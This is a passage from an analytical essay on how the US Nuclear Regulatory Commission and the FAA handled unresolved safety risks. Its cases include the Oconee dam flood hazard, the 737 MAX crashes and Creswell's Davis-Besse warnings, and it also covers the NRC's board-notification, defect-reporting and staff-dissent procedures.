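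This answers part of the criticism. If staff rank uncertain issues high, many should turn out harmless, so 33 closures without a requirement are not damning. But some closures were wrong. In 1985 the NRC closed the issue of whether debris could block the strainers that supply emergency cooling water, and required no changes at operating plants. Strainers then clogged at a Swedish plant in 1992, twice at Perry in Ohio in 1993, and at Limerick in Pennsylvania in 1995.

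In its answer, the NRC also says little about the delay. One threshold for high priority was a core-melt frequency of 1 in 2,000 a year, summed over all affected reactors. If an issue at that threshold stays open for 20 years, the chance of a core melt adds up to about 1 in 100. Such a risk can be far too large to leave unresolved that long, even if it doesn't justify shutting the plants immediately.

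### The dam above Oconee

The three reactors at Oconee in South Carolina stand about 12 miles downstream of Jocassee Dam. Duke Energy, which runs the plant, did not have to consider the dam's failure to get its original licence. If the dam burst, the wave would overtop a smaller dam beside the plant, flood the site and cut off its power. Oconee has a separate standby building that can keep the reactors safely shut down for about three days, with a wall to keep floodwater out.

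Duke estimated in 1983 that a dam failure would put five feet of water in the plant yard. In 1992 it did another study, for the federal agency that regulates hydroelectric dams, assuming the worst possible conditions, and found that the water would rise above the standby building's flood protection. According to NRC's *Issue 204*, Duke still concluded in its report on external hazards that flooding was not a special vulnerability, because it estimated the chance of core damage from a dam failure at about 1 in 140,000 a year.

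NRC inspectors came across the problem in 2006, after Duke had opened a hole in the standby building's flood wall for temporary cables. While assessing how much the hole mattered, the staff found that Duke had not properly addressed the flood heights in its own 1992 study. The staff later wrote that the safety documents alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

In 2007 the staff checked how Duke had calculated the chance of the dam failing. The usual method is to divide the number of failures of similar dams by the total number of years those dams have stood. Duke had left out failures of earth dams but counted the years those dams had stood, which made its result too low. The staff's own estimates were higher, and *Update on Oconee External Flooding Issue* (Khanna, 2010) gave 2.8 in 10,000 a year for large rock-filled dams.

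If the yearly chance of failure is *f*, the chance of at least one failure in *T* years is about *f* × *T* when that product is small. The table applies this approximation to the three estimates.

| Estimate | One year | Two years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 3,800 |
| NRC draft memo, about 2008 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
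| NRC staff, 2010 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 180 |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Flood Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* applied the last figure to the 20 years then left on Oconee's licence. The figure may be too high for Jocassee, which Duke inspected every two weeks and watched by camera, because it is an average that includes dams that got less attention. It also covers only the chance that the dam fails, and a meltdown would still require the flood to disable the standby building. Under the NRC's July 2026 proposal, an initiating event with the 2010 frequency would belong in the design basis, while one with Duke's frequency could get the more lenient treatment.

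*Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard*, an unsigned draft memo by Cunningham, Hiland and Gitter, recommended letting the plant run for two more years, through December 2010. They reasoned, sensibly, that the dam was unlikely to fail in that time, that an accident would take days to develop, and that drought had left the lake about 23 feet below full. But they also wrote that the plant's present configuration "does not afford adequate protection", the standard the Atomic Energy Act sets.

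The draft set a deadline but was weak on the other conditions. It gave no lake level or inspection result at which the reactors would have to shut down, even though one of its reasons for letting them keep running would disappear when the drought ended. Another reason was "compensatory measures", but an editing note left in the text suggests that a reader had circled the phrase and written "none?".

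Duke added substantial protection in 2010. It updated its emergency procedures, installed cameras and increased inspections. It also started building a temporary flood wall 580 feet long and 10 feet high, filled with 22,000 tons of sand, and a levee on the plant's intake dike. Khanna reported on 9 June that the NRC had drafted an order and would issue it very soon. On 22 June the NRC instead sent a letter confirming Duke's commitments.

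The permanent work took much longer. In June 2016 the NRC announced that Oconee's modifications would adequately protect it if the dam failed. That was more than five years after the draft's deadline and ten years after the inspectors found the hole in the wall. At the 2010 failure rate, the chance of a dam failure during those ten years was about 1 in 360. The draft had considered only two years, at a lower rate. Opponents of a further licence extension have since argued that Duke never fully carried out the flood protection that the NRC accepted in 2011.

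### A generic issue without an assessment

In August 2010 the NRC accepted dam-failure flooding into its generic issues programme. The proposal listed about 20 sites. Screening ended in July 2011 and found no immediate safety concern, but staff thought other plants might have similar hidden weaknesses. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, for example, the flood plan relied on workers stacking sandbags on top of floodgates, but inspectors found the gates were too narrow to hold a stack that could keep back four feet of water.

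After Fukushima, the NRC decided to have every plant recalculate its flood hazards. The dam issue no longer met the third criterion, because another programme was dealing with it, but managers kept it open to track it. The issue went straight to the implementation stage in March 2012. Ho Nieh, then head of the NRC's reactor office and now the agency's chair, confirmed in *Closure Recommendation for Generic Issue 204* (2020) that nobody ever did the second-stage assessment.

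Skipping the assessment was reasonable, since the new programme covered all floods and used modern methods. Six sites had to do the most detailed analysis, and a panel of managers decided that none needed further regulatory action. Nieh reported that many sites had improved their defences voluntarily. In 2019 the Commission had found that provisions requiring plants to prepare for the recalculated hazards failed the test for imposing new requirements on existing plants, so it removed them from a new rule. The agency closed the issue in September 2020, ten years after accepting it.

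### What the public was told about Oconee

People living near a monitored plant bear the risk while it keeps running, so they have a strong claim to know about it. On 19 April 2011, five weeks after the Fukushima accident, NRC staff held a public meeting near Oconee to discuss the plant's 2010 performance. According to a critical account, *Lying to the American Public about Nuclear Safety*, the staff never mentioned the June 2010 letter, which listed 15 measures to protect the reactors from a dam failure.

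In 2012 Richard Perkins, an NRC engineer who had worked on the screening analysis, complained to the inspector general that the agency had used security as an excuse to keep safety information out of the published version. An NRC spokesman told HuffPost that the agency had coordinated the redactions with the Department of Homeland Security and the two federal agencies responsible for dams (*Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*).

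Lawrence Criscione, another NRC engineer, sent the agency's chairman a letter that year, *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, and copied congressional staff. He wanted the inspector general to investigate whether the NRC was wrongly withholding flood documents. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader*, the inspector general investigated whether Criscione had broken the rules by releasing them.

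Criscione later took his complaint to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees. In its letter to the president (2017), the office reported that the NRC had investigated itself and found that it had acted appropriately. In its press release, *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), the office instead stated that the NRC's investigation had found 19 plants that failed to protect against flooding, but 19 was the number in Criscione's allegation.

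The security argument has some merit, because a saboteur could use exact figures for how high the water would rise and how soon the cores would melt. The public copy of the draft memo still omits those figures. Knowing that Duke had promised the NRC 15 flood protection measures seems much less useful to a saboteur. The secrecy also made it difficult for outsiders to challenge the flood analysis, which was disputed inside the agency. According to a document the NRC released, one employee formally objected to a draft letter accepting Duke's analysis as a bounding case, because the analysis did not assume the worst possible reservoir levels.

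### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the failure. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing began to rewrite the software.

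In early December, FAA engineers estimated that the fault, if left uncorrected, would cause 15.4 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, which they assumed would grow to about 4,800 aircraft. Press reports put that lifetime at 30 to 45 years, or about one fatal crash every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected instructions to pilots to control the risk until the new software was ready. On 10 March 2019, 97 days after the date on the assessment, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. A congressional committee made the forecast public in December 2019.

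With several hundred aircraft exposed to the same fault, the expected number of accidents depends on the size of the fleet as well as the time:

expected accidents = accidents per aircraft per year × number of aircraft × years

If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, 15.4 accidents is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Only about 350 aircraft had been delivered by the winter of 2018–19, so the forecast implied a small risk over the next few months. The table's last column uses a much higher rate, taken from the aircraft's actual record. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, fewer than 250 had been delivered and the first had been in service for less than 18 months, so there had been one crash in fewer than 375 aircraft-years.

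| Time allowed for the fix | 350 aircraft, FAA rate | 4,800 aircraft, FAA rate | 350 aircraft, one crash per 375 aircraft-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 days | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| One year | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two years | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

At the FAA's rate, the chance of a second crash within 97 days was about 1 in 100. The second crash could have been very bad luck, but the rate was more likely too low. A single crash is weak evidence for any rate, but the forecast and the record differed by a factor of at least 25, which was a reason for caution.

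The FAA's assessment reportedly assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly. Before the grounding, a faulty sensor is known to have triggered the software on three airline flights. On the first, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew recover, but the other two flights crashed. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the electric trim, as the FAA's instructions required, but they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying and later switched the power back on. The interim protection depended on a procedure that was much harder to carry out than the FAA had assumed.

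Boeing had expected to finish the software within months. US regulators approved the aircraft's return to service in November 2020, about two years after the first crash, although the second crash had led them to examine much more of the design. In December 2018, the FAA could have decided to restrict flights if Boeing missed its delivery date or if the software misfired again on any flight. It set no such condition, and was still defending the aircraft as airworthy the day after the second crash, when China had already grounded its fleet.

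## When decision-makers must be told before the analysis has been checked

An engineer who thinks a colleague's accident calculation is probably wrong may still have to show it to the judges who are about to rule on the plant. Finding out whether such a calculation is right can take years, as it did with steam explosions, but staff can usually tell within days whether it would affect the ruling if it were right. A duty to disclose depends on whether the calculation would affect the ruling, so staff can fulfil it without believing the claim.

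The main argument for such a duty is that staff who pass on only the analyses they accept make part of the decision themselves, because they have settled every doubt before the judges see the file. The main argument against it is that judges may receive many half-formed concerns and have no good way to sort them. The NRC's 1978 board notification policy was meant to address both problems.

### What the staff had to send

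Case, then acting head of the office that reviewed reactors, presented the policy to the commissioners in April 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Notification to Licensing Boards of Relevant and Material New Information* contains the office's working instructions, which covered licensing boards, the appeal boards that then reviewed their decisions, and the commissioners when a case reached them.

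Staff had to send the board new information that was "relevant and material", and they had to read those words liberally. Information qualified if it raised a new issue or could reasonably put an issue before the board in "a new or different light". It did not have to be correct, or even probable. A staff member who doubted that an item was relevant was supposed to recommend sending it anyway and state the doubt. Case's draft policy was even broader, requiring staff to send any item whose relevance they could not determine and leave that judgment to the board.

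When a company applied for a licence to operate a new plant, the duty covered any relevant safety or environmental question, even if no party had raised it. For an amendment to an existing operating licence, it covered only issues already in the hearing. If a plant had no open case, there was no board to notify. The duty would therefore have done little for people living near a plant like Oconee, where the dispute over the dam arose long after the reactors had started up.

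### Why the judges did not want everything

The staff had originally suggested sending boards its correspondence with the applicant from the beginning of a case so that the judges could follow how each issue developed, but the judges declined. Yore, the head of the licensing board panel, explained in his memorandum that a federal appeals court had defined the boards' job in 1974 as reviewing a record that the staff and the advisory committee had compiled. Judges who read the letters as they came in would be helping to compile that record.

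Yore also thought early disclosure was unnecessary because the parties already received the correspondence and could raise issues from it, and a board could order the staff to produce supporting documents. Alan Rosenthal, who headed the appeal panel, added that a board should be able to assume the staff's finished reports had "come to grips with all pertinent disclosures" unless somebody claimed otherwise. He worried about the volume of paper and hoped the staff would show some restraint.

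The NRC therefore decided that boards would receive environmental material only after the staff had published their final environmental statement, and safety material only after the supplement to the safety evaluation report that dealt with the advisory committee's comments. If a relevant item turned up earlier, the project manager had to make sure the staff's report discussed it, unless the staff had already resolved it.

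The judges' reasoning works well for letters between the staff and the applicant, which the parties could see, but less well for a disagreement within the staff. The parties could not raise an internal memo they had never seen, and the judges would not know to ask for it. So before the cut-off, the board depended on the staff to describe their own disagreement fairly.

### When an internal worry became a staff issue

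After the cut-off, staff had to quickly report information that came from outside the agency. The instructions gave two examples, an error in a supplier's computer model of emergency cooling and a newly reported geological feature at a site. It was harder to write a rule for worries that began inside the agency, because an engineer may have a dozen in a month and drop most of them after a conversation. Case's draft policy said that staff need not report these "immediately upon their conception".

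The staff's duty to inform the board began when they decided they needed more information from an outside source, such as the plant's owner, a supplier or one of the NRC's own contractors. A problem that justified commissioning an analysis or a test was important enough to report to the board. A board could therefore learn that a national laboratory was studying an accident before the laboratory had produced a result. Similarly, staff were to send the board a journal article if it called their positions into question or if they had decided to seek outside help with it.

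This trigger has an advantage over a vague standard like "serious concern" because a request to a contractor leaves a dated record, so someone can later check whether the board was told in time.

The weakness of this trigger is that managers control it. If an engineer calculates that a pipe will fail and the managers are not persuaded, they may never ask anyone outside to look into it, so the duty never clearly begins. The trigger can therefore exclude concerns that managers handled badly along with those that had little support. It also gives managers a small reason not to ask for an outside review, because they have to tell the judges if they send a doubtful calculation to a laboratory but may not have to if they set it aside.

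### Deadlines and the originator's second attempt

Staff were instructed not to delay a recommendation while they worked out how significant it was. Most recommendations were expected to go forward without a final answer, and staff had to tell the board later how they had resolved the matter. Senior managers logged every recommendation and what happened to it, and deadlines ran from the day the recommendation was logged.

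| Working days after logging | What the managers had to do |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pass on an item from another office if it belonged to the environmental or operating-reactor staff |
| 5 | Decide whether it was relevant and material, or ask the originator to clarify it |
| 6 | Work out which licensing cases it affected |
| 7 | Send a recommendation to the agency's lawyers |

A manager who judged an item irrelevant had to say so in a memorandum to the lawyers and to the person who had proposed it. That person could then submit a follow-up recommendation, which the managers had to forward, though they could attach their disagreement. This partly fixed the problem with the trigger, since an engineer could still press the point if managers never sought outside help. It only worked for engineers who knew about the option and were willing to contradict their managers in writing. It was also a narrower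 right than a formal dissent, because the agency had to pass the concern on but did not have to answer it.

The lawyers in the Office of the Executive Legal Director had the final say. Case assured the commissioners that the lawyers would not withhold anything the technical offices recommended sending, but his draft policy still let the lawyers decide. The instructions set no deadline for them, and the seven-day period did not include the time an item spent in another office before it reached the log.

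### Creswell's warnings about Davis-Besse

James Creswell was an NRC inspector who covered Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox, which had also built the reactors at Three Mile Island. In January 1979, less than three months before the accident there, Creswell asked the agency to tell licensing boards about several problems he had found.

The following dates come from records of the inquiries after the accident. These are memoranda in the *Deposition of Denwood Ross*, taken by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interview of James G. Keppler* (1979). Keppler ran the regional office where Creswell worked.

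| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 September 1977 | A relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and steam and water escaped into the containment |
| 20 October 1977 | Ross, a reactor official in Washington, forwarded a colleague's concerns about the event; Keppler later could not recall seeing them |
| 29 November 1977 | Davis-Besse lost outside power, and the reading for water in the pressurizer went off the scale for about five minutes |
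| August 1978 | Keppler learned that his inspectors had been waiting about eight months for the owner's analysis |
| Late 1978 | The analysis arrived, and Washington staff concluded that it raised no new safety question |
| 8 January 1979 | Creswell wrote the memorandum asking the agency to notify boards |
| 28 February | The inspection office's reactor division sent six of his items on for the boards |
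| 1 March | The inspection office sent them to the reactor office |
| 6 March | The reactor office recommended notification to the lawyers |
| 22 March | Creswell asked Keppler to shut Davis-Besse down, and Keppler refused |
| 28 March | The Three Mile Island accident began; the inspection office completed its evaluation of the six items the same day |
| 29 March | The inspection office said it would reconsider its evaluation of the pressurizer item |
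| 2 April | The reactor office sent the evaluations to the lawyers and asked its own specialists for a review |
| 30 April | The specialists had postponed that review because of work on the accident |

Some of the procedure worked. Keppler's office disagreed with Creswell but forwarded his request anyway. Keppler described his attitude as "we will notify the Board and let them make their decision". The reactor office took three working days from the inspection office's memorandum, well inside its limit of seven. Only a preliminary evaluation existed by then, so the office had not waited for a full one.

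Most of the delay occurred at stages the seven-day limit did not cover. The request spent 51 days in the inspection office before the office's reactor division passed it on. It then went to the lawyers, and 22 days later the accident began. None of these memoranda records that a board had received the items by then.

The NRC's public account does not quite match the paperwork. According to *Nuclear panel ignored reactor-risk warning* (The Press, 1979), a wire story in a New Zealand newspaper on 2 April, a spokesman said the agency had decided it did not need to notify the boards. A spokeswoman said the agency was reconsidering and that she expected the boards would now be told. The spokesman may have meant an earlier decision and not known about the 6 March recommendation, or the lawyers may have rejected it.

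The boards should probably have heard about the pressurizer well before Creswell's memorandum. Asking a plant's owner for analysis was one of the things that triggered the duty to tell them, and by August 1978 the inspectors had been seeking this owner's analysis for months. The request concerned a disputed safety question and had gone unanswered for most of a year, so it probably warranted notice even if, as managers could argue, reporting every routine request would overwhelm the boards.

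### Whether notification would have helped

The pressurizer is a tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. Operators at the time used its water level to judge how much water the whole system held. Creswell pointed out that the level had dropped below the gauge's range at Davis-Besse and that other Babcock & Wilcox plants might have the same problem. He added that the tank could empty completely if a plant running at full power lost the water supply to its steam generators.

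The inspection office accepted much of this in its evaluation of 28 March. It agreed that if the pressurizer emptied, small pockets of steam would form throughout much of the cooling system. But it concluded that the core would stay cool, because the circulating pumps would keep the pockets from joining together and the emergency injection pumps would start automatically and refill the system.

At Three Mile Island that morning, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and a relief valve stuck open. Coolant escaped, but steam forming elsewhere in the system raised the water level in the pressurizer, so the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency injection. Later they switched off the circulating pumps. The evaluation was reasonable about the machinery, but it failed because the operators, misled by the level indicator, cut back or switched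 off the two protections it relied on.

Creswell's pressurizer item concerned a level that was too low to read, while the operators at Three Mile Island saw one that was too high, so it was not a forecast of that accident. Another of his concerns was much closer to what happened there. He thought the Davis-Besse operators might have shut off the emergency injection too early in September 1977. When investigators raised this concern in their interview with Keppler, he told them he had not known about it.

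Prompt notification would also not have prevented the accident directly, because it would have gone to the boards for other reactors. The title of Creswell's memorandum named two further reactors planned at Davis-Besse and two at Midland in Michigan, none of which was running. Their boards could have questioned the staff, and a good question about operators might have led to a warning for other plants, but this would have had to happen within weeks. The memorandum's other items would have competed for the judges' attention. One was about fuel assemblies lifting slightly in the coolant flow and another about small swings in power, and the staff had fairly good reasons for thinking both minor.

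Even so, preparing the notification made the staff look more closely. While writing their evaluation, they noticed that the Davis-Besse safety analysis did not mention a possible loss of the water-level reading, and they promised to look into this "apparent omission". After the accident, Mattson (1979), in *Safety Concerns*, divided seven of Creswell's concerns among the agency's specialist groups and asked for answers by 15 June.

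Strained personal relations probably also slowed things down. Keppler called Creswell a sharp engineer who was very hard to talk to, and said he frustrated his supervisors by coming back with slightly different versions of problems they thought they had settled. Creswell had not used the region's own system for inspectors' concerns, and by the time he asked Keppler to shut the plant, he had already taken his worries to two commissioners. Keppler spent more than three hours with him and told him he was free to take the matter elsewhere.

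Missed notifications were a wider problem. *Licensing Practices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes a report that attributed them to the staff who handled the information rather than to specific faults in the procedures. Creswell's case only partly supports that explanation. People were slow, but the reactor office's instructions didn't specify how fast the lawyers, or the office where the concern began, had to act.

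### The Brookhaven update

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had handled a much more alarming analysis without any such procedure. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the 1957 study of severe reactor accidents. Congress was about to consider renewing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. The 1957 figures had helped to justify the act.

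The 1957 study had estimated up to 3,400 deaths. The update assumed a reactor about six times as powerful, with no working containment, and its working papers estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The analysts had no way to calculate how likely such an accident was. The commission did not publish the work. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy that the damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 estimate, but that an accident was very unlikely. He did not give the new estimate of deaths. Congress renewed the Act that year. The commission released the working papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

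Seaborg told Congress that the risk was small but that the damage could be "substantially greater" than the earlier figure, so this was not a complete concealment. The commission also had a decent reason to worry about the new figure, which rested on extreme assumptions and came without a probability, much like the peaks that the *Washington Post* printed in 1982. But Congress was deciding how much liability to take off the industry. The size of the worst accident matters a great deal for that decision, and "substantially greater" could have meant either twice the earlier figure or thirteen times it.

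The 1978 procedure covered licensing boards, not Congress, but its approach would have given legislators more information. The commission's request to Brookhaven would have been enough to trigger a notice. The figures would have followed, with a staff assessment explaining that they assumed no containment and that nobody could say how probable the accident was. Legislators could then have decided for themselves how far to discount the figures. Instead, that decision was made by the commission, which had an interest in the answer because it promoted nuclear power.

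### Defects that suppliers find

Board notification helps only if the NRC has the information, and a supplier's engineers often find a fault first. In 1974 Congress required the directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies to report serious defects to the NRC. The agency's rule, issued in 1977 and known as Part 21, covers companies that build, own or run licensed plants and those that supply safety-related parts or services. Lochbaum and Prevatte reported the Susquehanna fuel pools under this rule.

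A company that discovers a possible defect must work out whether it could create a "substantial safety hazard", broadly a major loss of protection for the public. Amendments in 1991 gave it 60 days. If it can't finish by then, it must send the NRC an interim report describing the problem and state when it will finish. Once a responsible officer learns of a confirmed defect, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to report in writing. A supplier that can't do the evaluation must tell its customers within five working days so that they can do it. Officers who knowingly fail to report face civil penalties.

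Part 21 comes closer than board notification to a duty to report what one believes, because the company evaluates the defect before reporting it. The interim report prevents the company from keeping an unfinished evaluation private indefinitely. It does not help if the company never recognises that it has found a defect, or decides too readily that the hazard is not substantial.

Babcock & Wilcox had a chance to warn plants after the September 1977 event at Davis-Besse. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, one of its engineers, warned colleagues in writing that operators who shut off emergency injection too early could uncover the core, and he urged the company to give plants clearer instructions. The company did not send them before the Three Mile Island accident. In the summer of 1979, newspapers reported that the company's internal analyses might have prevented that accident or made it much less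 severe if operators had received them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied to questions about those reports in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. In 1980 the NRC proposed to fine the company $100,000 for failing to report what it knew.

Dunn's warning fits Part 21 awkwardly because the equipment he described worked, and the danger was in what operators would do with the emergency pumps. A company that thinks of a defect as a faulty valve or a bad weld could easily miss one in its own instructions.

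Under Case's draft policy, the inspection office was to identify defect reports relevant to a pending case and pass them towards the boards. A supplier's warning could therefore reach a judge only after the supplier had decided to report it, an inspector had seen its relevance, a reactor manager had agreed and the lawyers had sent it.

### Who decides now

The Office of the General Counsel has taken over the work of the former Office of the Executive Legal Director. Its lawyers represent the staff before licensing boards and also handle notifications to those boards. The lawyers who send a board a document unfavorable to the staff may therefore also be defending the staff's position in the same case.

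In a 1973 decision about the McGuire plant in North Carolina, an appeal board held that every party, not only the staff, must tell the board about new information that is relevant and material to the case. This includes the applicant, who may hear from its own contractors long before the NRC does. An applicant that fails to report such information risks a penalty if the omission is discovered, but the other parties may have no way to discover it.

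The hearing rules that took effect this month weaken Yore's argument for a cut-off, because boards no longer have to wait for the staff's report. If the staff hold back an internal doubt until they publish their evaluation, a board could finish hearing the issue it concerns without knowing about it.

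## Formal routes for staff and contractors who disagree

The NRC expects an engineer who disagrees with a colleague or manager to start by talking to a supervisor, and most disagreements end there. These talks have no time limit, and nobody has to keep notes. Under the agency's "open door" policy, the engineer can also raise the matter with any other manager.

If discussion doesn't resolve a disagreement, the formal route depends on whether the agency has already taken a position. A nonconcurrence is a formal objection to a document that is still in draft. A differing professional opinion (DPO) is an objection to a position the agency has put on record, for example in a signed letter. An employee whose nonconcurrence is unsuccessful can file a DPO on the same point once the document is issued.

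The inspector general investigates misconduct, waste and reprisal rather than whether a flood calculation is right. Employees can also go to Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, whether or not they have filed a DPO. In the Oconee dispute, Perkins and Criscione went to the inspector general because they thought the agency was hiding information. The employee who thought a draft letter wrongly accepted Duke's analysis objected to the letter itself.

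### Objecting to a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, the people responsible for its content sign to show that they agree with it. Under the agency's directive on nonconcurrence (NRC, 2020), any employee asked to sign can refuse and ask for a response. So can any employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document. Other employees need a manager's permission to use the process, and contractors cannot use it.

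The objector fills in a form with the reasons and a proposed alternative, and the supervisor can add comments. If the objector wants an evaluation, a coordinator writes one and a senior manager above the person signing the document approves it. The package, including the objection, then goes back to everyone on the sign-off list, and those who have already signed can withdraw their agreement.

A nonconcurrence can also delay a decision, because the document normally has to wait for the evaluation. In rare cases the signer can go ahead early after consulting the head of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the process. The 2020 directive set no fixed time limit. The schedule depended on the document's due date, which managers were supposed to extend if the objection needed longer.

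An employee who wants to avoid a dispute can instead ask to be removed from the list. The supervisor must then tell the signer about the disagreement, but nobody has to respond to it.

### A DPO from filing to release

Under the directive on the DPO process (NRC, 2023), the dissenter has to identify the agency's position, explain what is wrong with it, describe what could happen if the agency keeps it, and propose an alternative. The dissenter is also asked on the form to rate the issue's safety significance, its complexity and the need for prompt action as high, medium or low.

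The programme manager screens the form. The issue must relate to the agency's mission, and the agency must already have settled its position. The manager rejects repeat issues unless the dissenter has significant new information. The manager can then try "rapid resolution", which usually means a meeting between the dissenter and the official who will decide the case. If they agree on what to do and the dissenter withdraws the DPO, the case closes. Otherwise the case goes to a panel.

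| Step | Goal under the 2023 directive, in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | 10 |
| Setting up the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Written decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The panel normally has three members, including one chosen from a list the dissenter can supply. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office. As far as possible, no member should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel first agrees a short summary of the issues with the dissenter, so that it doesn't answer an easier question than the one the dissenter asked. It can interview people and bring in outside experts, such as a national laboratory. It must ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives.

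The panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. The same official decides, with the lawyers, whether to notify a licensing board, and has the final say on which parts of the file the public can see. An office director who rejects a dissent therefore has a lot of control over who hears about it.

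An employee who is unhappy with the decision on a differing professional opinion (DPO) has 15 business days to appeal. The appeal goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff manager, or to the Commission if the office reports directly to it. The goal for an answer was 77 business days. The appeal must stay within the original issues and does not require a new panel, and the result is final. If every step met its goal, a DPO and its appeal would take about 45 weeks.

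The Commission may hear about a dissent much earlier, because the programme manager informs the commissioners if it appears to involve an immediate danger or a decision they are about to make. When staff send the Commission a document connected with a differing professional opinion (DPO), they must enclose the case file. The signer can leave the dissent out of the document itself, so a commissioner who reads only that document might miss it.

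Files on a differing professional opinion (DPO) stay non-public while the case is open, and the agency keeps them for 30 years after the case closes. The dissenter can ask for public release, but managers decide. If the agency has released a DPO connected with a document it puts out for public comment, the Federal Register notice must mention the DPO and give the file's location. Outsiders can then read an internal technical argument that they would struggle to construct themselves.

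The programme does not accept anonymous submissions, but a dissenter who wants confidentiality can file through a manager who agrees to act as a stand-in. A request under the Freedom of Information Act could still expose the dissenter's name.

### The contractor's version

A contractor's right to dissent depends on two clauses that the NRC puts in cost-reimbursement contracts for professional services. NRC's *Resolving differing professional views* limits this right to health and safety concerns directly associated with the contractor's own work. An analyst hired to model a flood could dispute how the NRC uses the flood study, but probably not the NRC's position on fuel pools. A subcontractor submits its dissent through the main contractor, which must pass it on but need not endorse it.

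The 2023 directive requires contractors to follow NRC's *Procedures for Resolving Differing Professional Views* (1999), which still uses the programme's older name. The NRC may pay for up to eight hours of writing. If the contract has too little money left to cover that, the contractor can ask for more before starting, but the clause does not provide payment for work beyond the eight hours. Eight hours is probably enough to write up an existing calculation, but it is not enough to do a new one.

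A contractor's dissent goes to the office director or regional administrator responsible for the contract. A panel takes about a week to check that it has enough information and typically reports within 30 days after that. The official normally decides within another week. On paper this was much quicker than the 27 weeks for employees, but the contractor cannot appeal the official's decision. The clause requires the office to keep the file for only a year, although the 2023 directive applies its longer retention rules to contractors too.

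An employee who files a DPO has civil service protections, but a contractor is complaining to an office that may decide whether to hire the firm again. The main contractor may also be reluctant to forward the complaint. The directive forbids reprisal against contractors, but it would be hard to prove that a firm lost its next contract because of a dissent.

In a 2021 estimate of paperwork burden, the NRC assumed six contractor dissents a year, at five hours each. This planning figure looks high beside the agency's later count of about ten or fewer formal cases a year in total. According to the same 2021 document, some contractors can also make their views known by publishing their research, but they must first send the NRC the draft. If the draft touches on agency policy, the NRC can add a disclaimer that the findings are the authors' own.

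These clauses may not cover everyone who writes accident studies for the NRC. The agency commissions much of its national laboratory work through agreements with the Department of Energy, so any right a laboratory analyst has to dissent may be set out in those agreements instead.

### The March 2026 revision

On 6 March 2026 the NRC introduced a much faster timetable for its Differing Views Program. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the numbers.

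| | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconcurrence | 59 business days, in practice | 11 to 15 business days |
| DPO | 135 business days, a goal the agency sometimes missed | 11 to 21 business days |

The agency tried the new process on two nonconcurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. Nuclear News mentions no trial of the DPO process, which uses a panel and is harder to shorten.

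NRC staff now use a screening tool to rank each case by safety significance, and the agency devotes more resources to higher-ranked cases. Staff also check whether the agency has already addressed the issue, and if so they don't review it again. People assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is finished. In the past they did this work on top of their normal jobs, which caused much of the delay.

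Pressure for the change also came from outside the NRC. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to consider updating the process so that the effect of a dissent on decisions and schedules is "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". In the same section, Congress asked for inspection procedures that match resources to significance, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Executive Order 14300 then set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals, enforced by limits on the fees the NRC can collect, as POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains. A DPO and appeal lasting 45 weeks would take up more than half of an 18-month review.

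Some former insiders had asked for similar changes. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, reported on a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors. They recommended matching the response to the safety significance of the issue and creating more ways to settle a DPO without sending it up the hierarchy. The participants knew the system well, but 20 of the 26 former NRC positions listed for them were on the Commission or in management, and only one was plain "engineer".

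Speed matters more for nonconcurrences than for DPOs. A nonconcurrence holds up a document, so a 59-day review can delay a licence. A DPO concerns a position the agency has already taken, and filing one does not by itself suspend it. A slow DPO review mainly takes up staff time and keeps the dissenter and the public waiting for an answer.

### Who decides what is significant

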